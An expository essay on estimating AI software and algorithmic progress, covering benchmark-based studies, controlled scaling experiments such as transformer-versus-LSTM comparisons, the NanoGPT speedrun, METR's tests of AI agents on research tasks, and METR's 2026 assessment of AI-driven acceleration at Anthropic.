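How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. Benchmarks, or standard tests, measure abilities more directly, but the best models soon score close to 100% on them, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

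They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. The two are hard to separate, because developers usually introduce better software and larger training runs at the same time. The study therefore estimated k within families of models that Meta had built in several sizes using the same methods: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

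e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

Estimates of software progress varied widely across the three families. Llama 2 implied 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implied 20×, and the intervals ran from 1× to 50×. The Llama 3.1 figure was the highest because that family had the lowest k. The less capability seems to improve with added compute, the more of the observed improvement must be attributed to software. Garfinkel's pessimism about compute therefore implies optimism about software, as long as people agree on how much AI has improved.

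*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of using models rather than training them. It combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the amount of text each model processed and produced on a benchmark to calculate the cost of running the whole benchmark. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

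Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a software improvement of about 3× a year. For GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the figure at 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

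The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3× and 18× a year because they were larger and generated longer reasoning. With the cost of running the test held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Studies that count only training compute leave out spending on running models, so gains from that spending can be counted as software progress.

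### The range of estimates

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Including error bars, the published estimates ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess was around 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This guess covers all training compute, including post-training.

| Source | Quantity that falls | Fall per year | Range given |
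|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute for a given error in predicting text | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, from updated data) |
| *Rosetta Stone* paper | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| MIRI | Training compute for a given capability | 16× (median level) | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%, one benchmark) |
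| Epoch AI review | All training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

One comparison gives some support to the lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho converted the difference into compute, using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and found a gain of 2× to 5× a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one exam, but it doesn't depend on a complicated statistical model.

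### Why the estimates are fragile

Researchers have few models to work with because they need each model's release date, a capability score comparable with those of other models, and the compute used to train it, which companies often keep secret. With so little data, one pair of models can produce an absurd trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement were repeated every month, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

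Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress, because developers can train models to do well on the tests without improving them as much at real work. Ho thinks this calls for only a little more scepticism, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Post-training could push the estimates the other way, as it has brought some of the largest recent gains. The 2024 study left it out, and later ones cover it poorly because companies publish little about its compute use. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Ho's review estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on tests of science and mathematics.

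A more serious objection is to the assumption that software quality depends only on the date, which would mean that every company and university had equally good software in any given year. This is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Parker Whitfill, 2025) shows how the assumption can bias the results. Developers decide how large a training run to attempt after seeing how well their methods work on smaller ones, so the size of a run may depend on software quality.

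If the developers with the best software also use the most data, the statistical model wrongly attributes some of their advantage to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if good software lets developers win with smaller training runs. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but the method's estimate was 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

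Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. The parameter β in the equation above describes how much extra data helps. β was about 0.37 in experiments that varied the data while keeping the algorithms fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at around 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is b/β, so correcting β alone would make that rate about nine times smaller. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given error would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

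Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two figures for β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues blamed the size of the models in their data. The Rosetta Stone paper avoids part of the problem by estimating the value of compute within families that share the same software. But that estimate relies on just twelve models, and a family's software may not be typical of the field.

### Data, distillation and one-off gains

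Even if the total is right, calling it "algorithmic progress" may be misleading. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year, software should have become about a million times more efficient between them. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with their designs, which are broadly similar despite several differences.

Better training data could explain much of the gap. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which he says is far better despite having a practically identical architecture and training set-up. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba used large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions for Qwen3. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which is around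 $1 billion a year each and apparently comes mostly from AI developers buying data.

Much of this data closely matches what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He takes the need for so much expert-written material as a sign that models still lack the general learning ability AGI would require. This claim goes further than his evidence, and he admits that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements. He suggested testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

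*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest data and recipes together cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. The separate gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would give a factor of 44.

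Millidge seems to be right about small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. The biggest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4's. Small models have little room for useless text, so careful filtering may help them more. The researchers also note that many improvements to model design were meant to keep very large training runs stable, and these would show little benefit at this scale. Such improvements let developers use more hardware rather than reducing how much they need. The experiment also left out artificial data and material written by experts, so it tested only part of Millidge's case.

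Some of the measured gain may also come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count just the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge software improvement even though someone had to train the large model first. Distillation can't explain all of the gain, since the Rosetta Stone paper removed models known to be distilled and still found rapid progress.

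Steven Byrnes, whose low estimate of the brain's computing needs appeared earlier, thinks that core learning algorithms have improved much less than the headline rates suggest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates that their efficiency rose less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The largest gain he counts came from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, which he thinks cut the computing needed by a factor of two or three.

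Byrnes treats the transformer as a one-off change that keeps inflating later measurements of software progress, because its advantage grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured that growth in experiments.

Some engineering gains may be double-counted too. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, and connecting them all lowers the figure to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made a real 1.5-fold improvement, but multiplying that by the growth in the number of chips overstates effective compute, because the company uses each chip no better than it did before the purchase. Such gains are also limited, since no company can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

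Byrnes accepts that prices, after adjustments, fall about 3× a year, but he attributes most of the fall to distillation, in which developers train small models on the output of larger ones. The small models then improve as the largest ones do. If he is right, the match between the 3× figure for prices and the older 3× figure for training is largely a coincidence and isn't evidence for either.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost around $43,000 to train in 2019. The 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he is far from an expert on training language models. His distinctions between sources of progress are more useful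 than his figures, which are mostly guesses.

Ho gives weight to both better data and the growing advantage of a few designs, but he doubts that either fully accounts for the measured rates. Capabilities kept improving in the year before his review, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than an advantage in design that depends on larger training runs.

### Has progress sped up?

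Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress was still following a straight line. It used four measures: Epoch AI's general capability index, METR's time horizons on a log scale, an index of mathematics scores, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

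Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it is unclear whether this was a single change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. The Rosetta Stone paper found nearly the same thing, but its method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

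WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have concentrated on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much in fields such as law or management.

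The acceleration did not come from software alone. Reasoning models depend on new training methods, but they also use more compute for each answer, and companies adopted the methods and increased the compute at about the same time. The clearest recent jump in capability therefore came from a software idea that gave developers a profitable new use for hardware.

### The residual and the binding constraint

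The evidence suggests that better software makes models perhaps a few times more compute-efficient each year on the abilities that benchmarks measure, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. This is enough to rule out forecasts based on hardware alone. Even at Byrnes's figure of 30% a year, a decade of better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given result about 14-fold.

Measuring software progress from released models is not enough to identify the binding constraint, because that depends on where the gains came from. If a company got them by paying experts to write training data, its limit may be money or the supply of experts. If it distilled a larger model, it first needed the compute to train that model. If the gains came from a design that helps more at larger scales, they would stop growing when training runs stopped growing. Only new algorithms that save compute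 at any scale would show that research can replace hardware, and even then the researchers may have needed many chips to find them.

Researchers can't distinguish these cases using released models because compute, staff and spending on data rose together for most of the period. In the year when training compute grew little, companies could still spend more on data and experiments. Whitfill suggests running experiments that change either the algorithms or the compute while keeping the other fixed.

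## Training experiments that isolate the effect of algorithms

Some researchers have run experiments of the kind Whitfill suggests. They train a model twice on the same text, once with an innovation and once without, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss (the model's error in predicting text). The ratio is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. The experimenters choose both the algorithm and the size of the run, so they avoid the selection bias in estimates from released models. Few organisations can afford to retrain a frontier model several times, so nearly all the public evidence comes from very small models.

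### Removing one innovation at a time

The most complete attempt so far is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group based mainly at MIT. The researchers began with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed.

| Component | Purpose | Change | Saving in training compute |
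|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The rule for adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.7–1.9× |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each layer's main step to before it | 1.9× |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the words | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.4× |
| Activation function | Lets layers compute more than weighted sums | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.2× |
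| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments during training | Older schedules to the current one | Under 1.05× |

These savings are modest, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with older versions of the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that the modern design would be about 3.4 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.3 times as efficient. They compare testing one old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. They also found that papers introducing an innovation usually reported larger gains than later papers did.

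Together, the innovations they tested saved less than a factor of 10. They estimated that untested innovations would add less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over roughly the same period. Either that estimate was far too high or most of the gain does not appear in small models.

### Why some gains grow with compute

The researchers then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. A transformer can use every earlier word directly, and during training it can process all the words of a text at once.

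The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, using about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. To reach the same loss, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version of the paper puts the two figures at 7.9 and 29.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the avoidable part of each design's loss falls along a straight line as compute grows. If the lines were parallel, the better design would save the same factor at every scale. But the transformer's line is steeper, so the gap between the two widens. The fitted equations have the form

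loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and C is training compute. A is a constant for each design, and α is the steepness of the line: 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's saving is therefore proportional to C^0.39.

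Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4. Going from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP should raise it from 6.3× to about 24×, close to the measured 26×. If the lines continued to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the saving would be about 10,000×, with no change to either design.

Hardware and software are complements here, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about six for a developer with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and by a factor of thousands for one with 10²³. Extra compute also helps a transformer more, with a tenfold increase removing about 19% of its avoidable loss, compared with 14% of an LSTM's.

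The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between larger models and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. Given ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The two methods give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but at around 10²³ FLOP the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10. The MIT group calculated this reduction from published equations instead of training models to measure it.

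The first version of the paper gave a total gain of 21,400× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, including a further factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs. The two scale-dependent changes made up 91% of this gain on a log scale. The revised version extrapolates only to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the largest runs of 2023, and gives a total gain of 3,360×. This is about half the first version's estimate for 2023, but the scale-dependent changes still make up 88% of it on a log scale.

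The measured rate of software progress also depends on the design used as the baseline. If developers trained the same modern design with more compute each year, their software would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, treats such scale-dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would fail if compute could still grow. It adds that the finding can support arguments for and against an intelligence explosion.

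### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. A claim about 10²³ FLOP is therefore an extrapolation of at least five orders of magnitude, over which a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. The researchers tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, while holding the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total.

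Poor tuning could also explain part of the difference in slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. The MIT group found that turning off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising the training text, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and changing other settings might reduce it further. But Droppo and Elibol had found in 2021 that transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

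The experiments leave out better training data and all post-training, both of which have contributed a lot to recent progress. For the period up to 2023, the total is three times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000× in the first version and between six and seven times smaller in the revision. Better data could plausibly explain much of the gap.

### Whether large advances need large experiments

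Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until training runs are large. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, as well as to use. If researchers could discover compute-dependent innovations at small scale, they would need large machines only to use them.

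In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small models based on GPT-2 at two sizes. Three compute-independent innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5: layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation. The compute-dependent innovations made small models worse and gave roughly no net benefit as the models grew.

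This disadvantage shrank with size, which fits the theory, but the experiment never reached a size at which the compute-dependent innovations helped. Evidence for their large benefits comes from earlier publications. For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used results from the paper that introduced it. The basic version needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. A larger version needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to perform about as well as a system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, or 52 times as much.

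Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the innovations were classified, which was based partly on whether they appeared in small models or only in the largest ones. But developers may use an innovation only in large models for reasons other than training efficiency. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs, which matters more as models grow. Josephson counts it as compute-dependent but gives it no gain in training efficiency.

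Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments worldwide now approach the size of a frontier run. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading company's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers can get.

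The MIT experiments partly support Davidson. The transformer's advantage was already visible at 10¹⁵ FLOP and was clearly larger by 3 × 10¹⁶. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017, so a university could have afforded to discover that the transformer scales better. But the history of Chinchilla favours Josephson. Kaplan's team got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because their models were too small, and the mistake became expensive only when developers followed their advice at larger scales.

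### Progress at a fixed small scale

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, until it reaches a set loss on a fixed collection of web text. They can change almost anything about the network's design and training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 records.

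Most of the improvement came early. The record had fallen to three minutes by January 2025 and, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, stayed near that level until July, then began to fall again. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas 3 times faster, and inventions made during the contest 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31×. Only one of the first 20 records was based mainly on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

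The contest therefore shows how much good ideas can achieve on fixed hardware, but not how much work and computing it took to find them. Much of that work took place elsewhere before the contest began, and some of it may have needed much larger machines.

Nearly all the time saved came from doing less calculation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT study, attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to using the chips better. Counting from the original GPT-2 in 2019, it finds that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates from released models. The MIT experiments imply almost the same rate for models of this size between 2012 and 2023, but the agreement is partly coincidence. For 2019 to 2023, where the periods overlap, the predicted gain is 2.9× based on the experiments and 6.8× based on the speedrun rate. The gap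 may be because some speedrun tricks work only in very small models, or because the experiments left out some innovations.

### What people and AI agents pay for further gains

In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much labour each 1% improvement in the speedrun took. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours of work and together made training 9.8% faster. It also used a language model to estimate the labour behind every record and corrected the estimates, which were too low. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Total labour over the two years was about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

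The cost of a 1% gain seems to have stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although one would expect good ideas to become harder to find. The contributors said fewer good ideas were left, but they had become faster at testing ideas. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. The estimate leaves out much of the time people spent thinking and talking about the contest, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

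These contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At typical rental prices, a two-minute run on eight chips costs about a dollar, so a contributor can afford to try hundreds of ideas.

METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 trying to beat it. It compared them with people using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. For example, an agent has a horizon of $3,000 if it achieves as much with $3,000 as people would, and then finds little more.

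The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 found an improvement of about 1%, which gives a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, which gives $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's would be only $120 if people could get a 1% gain for $1,000 instead of $2,500, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

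The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". In most runs, the agents spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, a very different split from the human contributors', although METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar pattern in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Its agents beat the human record by 2%, cutting it from 2,990 steps to 2,930, after about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. They were good at combining known methods and adjusting settings but struggled to come up with new ideas, which they partly made up for by using more compute.

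Newer models design experiments much better than older ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished research tasks, including choosing training data and pretraining language models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code, so the tested model's programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human result served as the standard.

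Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.2 to 4.4) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The compute savings of the best models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of compute used, have improved at the same rate since 2023. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, so models may have less of an advantage in research where results take weeks.

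Choosing better experiments makes existing chips more productive. If a lab's researchers learn as much from one experiment as they used to learn from two, the lab can progress as though it had twice the time on the same machines. Jaffe and Sherburn note that this differs from having twice as many chips. A longer series of experiments lets researchers learn from each result before planning the next, while extra chips only let them run more experiments at once.

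### From small models to frontier training

Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun's third record, is the clearest case of a small-scale result that carried over to large models. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun model. Studies of Muon at several scales have found that it barely changes the slope of the scaling line. Its saving is therefore a roughly constant factor, which a small experiment can estimate fairly well.

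Many other speedrun tricks probably don't carry over to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some are unlikely to scale, and contributors have an incentive to fit their settings closely to one model and one target. The speedrun's innovations did save almost as much on a model with 1.5 billion weights as on one with 124 million, but that is only a twelvefold increase in size. Training the small models takes around 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 500 million times less than training Grok 4.

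A small test can also reject an idea that would have worked in a large model. Trying each idea at several sizes and comparing slopes would help, but as the case of Chinchilla shows, the slope can be misleading if all the sizes are small. METR notes that developers may not be able to measure the benefit of some pretraining methods accurately until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. Ideas are the bottleneck in the speedrun, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a frontier company, where one trial can cost more than the $250,000 of labour that went into the whole contest.

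## Evidence from inside AI companies and from chip restrictions

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about what was limiting frontier companies' progress. That November, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI released measurements of its own models going back to 2022. US limits on chip exports offer another kind of evidence, because they force skilled Chinese developers to work with less hardware than their American rivals.

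### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews with key employees and examined internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

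In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That may be true, but readers must rely on METR's judgement for much of what follows.

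METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

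The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

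The shape of the trend is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the scores and found that they fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new top tier of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, some of the measured acceleration was a one-off gain, but progress still sped up considerably.

### Training compute and AI assistance

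METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't mean that training compute stopped growing or mattering. In the earlier example, a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and its software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Scores on a capability index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the rate of improvement requires effective compute to grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fivefold, software efficiency has to grow 225 / 5 = 45-fold a year instead of threefold.

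That would require very large improvements in software, and METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reason. Progress had relied on growing compute, and research tends to show diminishing returns, so other inputs would have had to increase remarkably to produce one.

METR thinks the input that increased was research labour, supplied by AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On that guess, AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9× rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

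Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR warns that such reports are hard to interpret. But if they are even roughly right, research labour has grown far more than the pace of progress. Either returns to labour diminish steeply, or something else, such as compute for experiments, is in short supply. Economists try to separate these possibilities with models of research bottlenecks.

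Progress made with AI assistance also depends on hardware, because the assistants run on chips. A company that moves chips from training models to running AI researchers is still using hardware to speed up progress, but a count of training FLOP would not show it. The trade can be worthwhile, since the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep its AI agents.

METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But an input can be the main limit on progress without stopping it, so Anthropic might still gain more from extra chips than from extra researchers, or the reverse. METR warns that it is not confident in its current view, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times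 as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view.

The capability index could bias the result in either direction. It concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

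Another disclosure supports METR's conclusion about compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report on his post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Grok 4, released a year earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's largest models may well be among the exceptions, so this shows only that developers no longer need record-breaking training runs to build very capable models.

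### OpenAI's record of pretraining

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* in 2026. It tracks how well the company's base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, predict unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the training experiments described earlier. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

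A model that always gave the correct next token a 100% chance would score 0, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a 37% chance. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. In 2026, OpenAI's models fell below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

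These differences look small compared with the differences in the models' abilities. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure most of what post-training adds, as the following figures from Kaplan's post show. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
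|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

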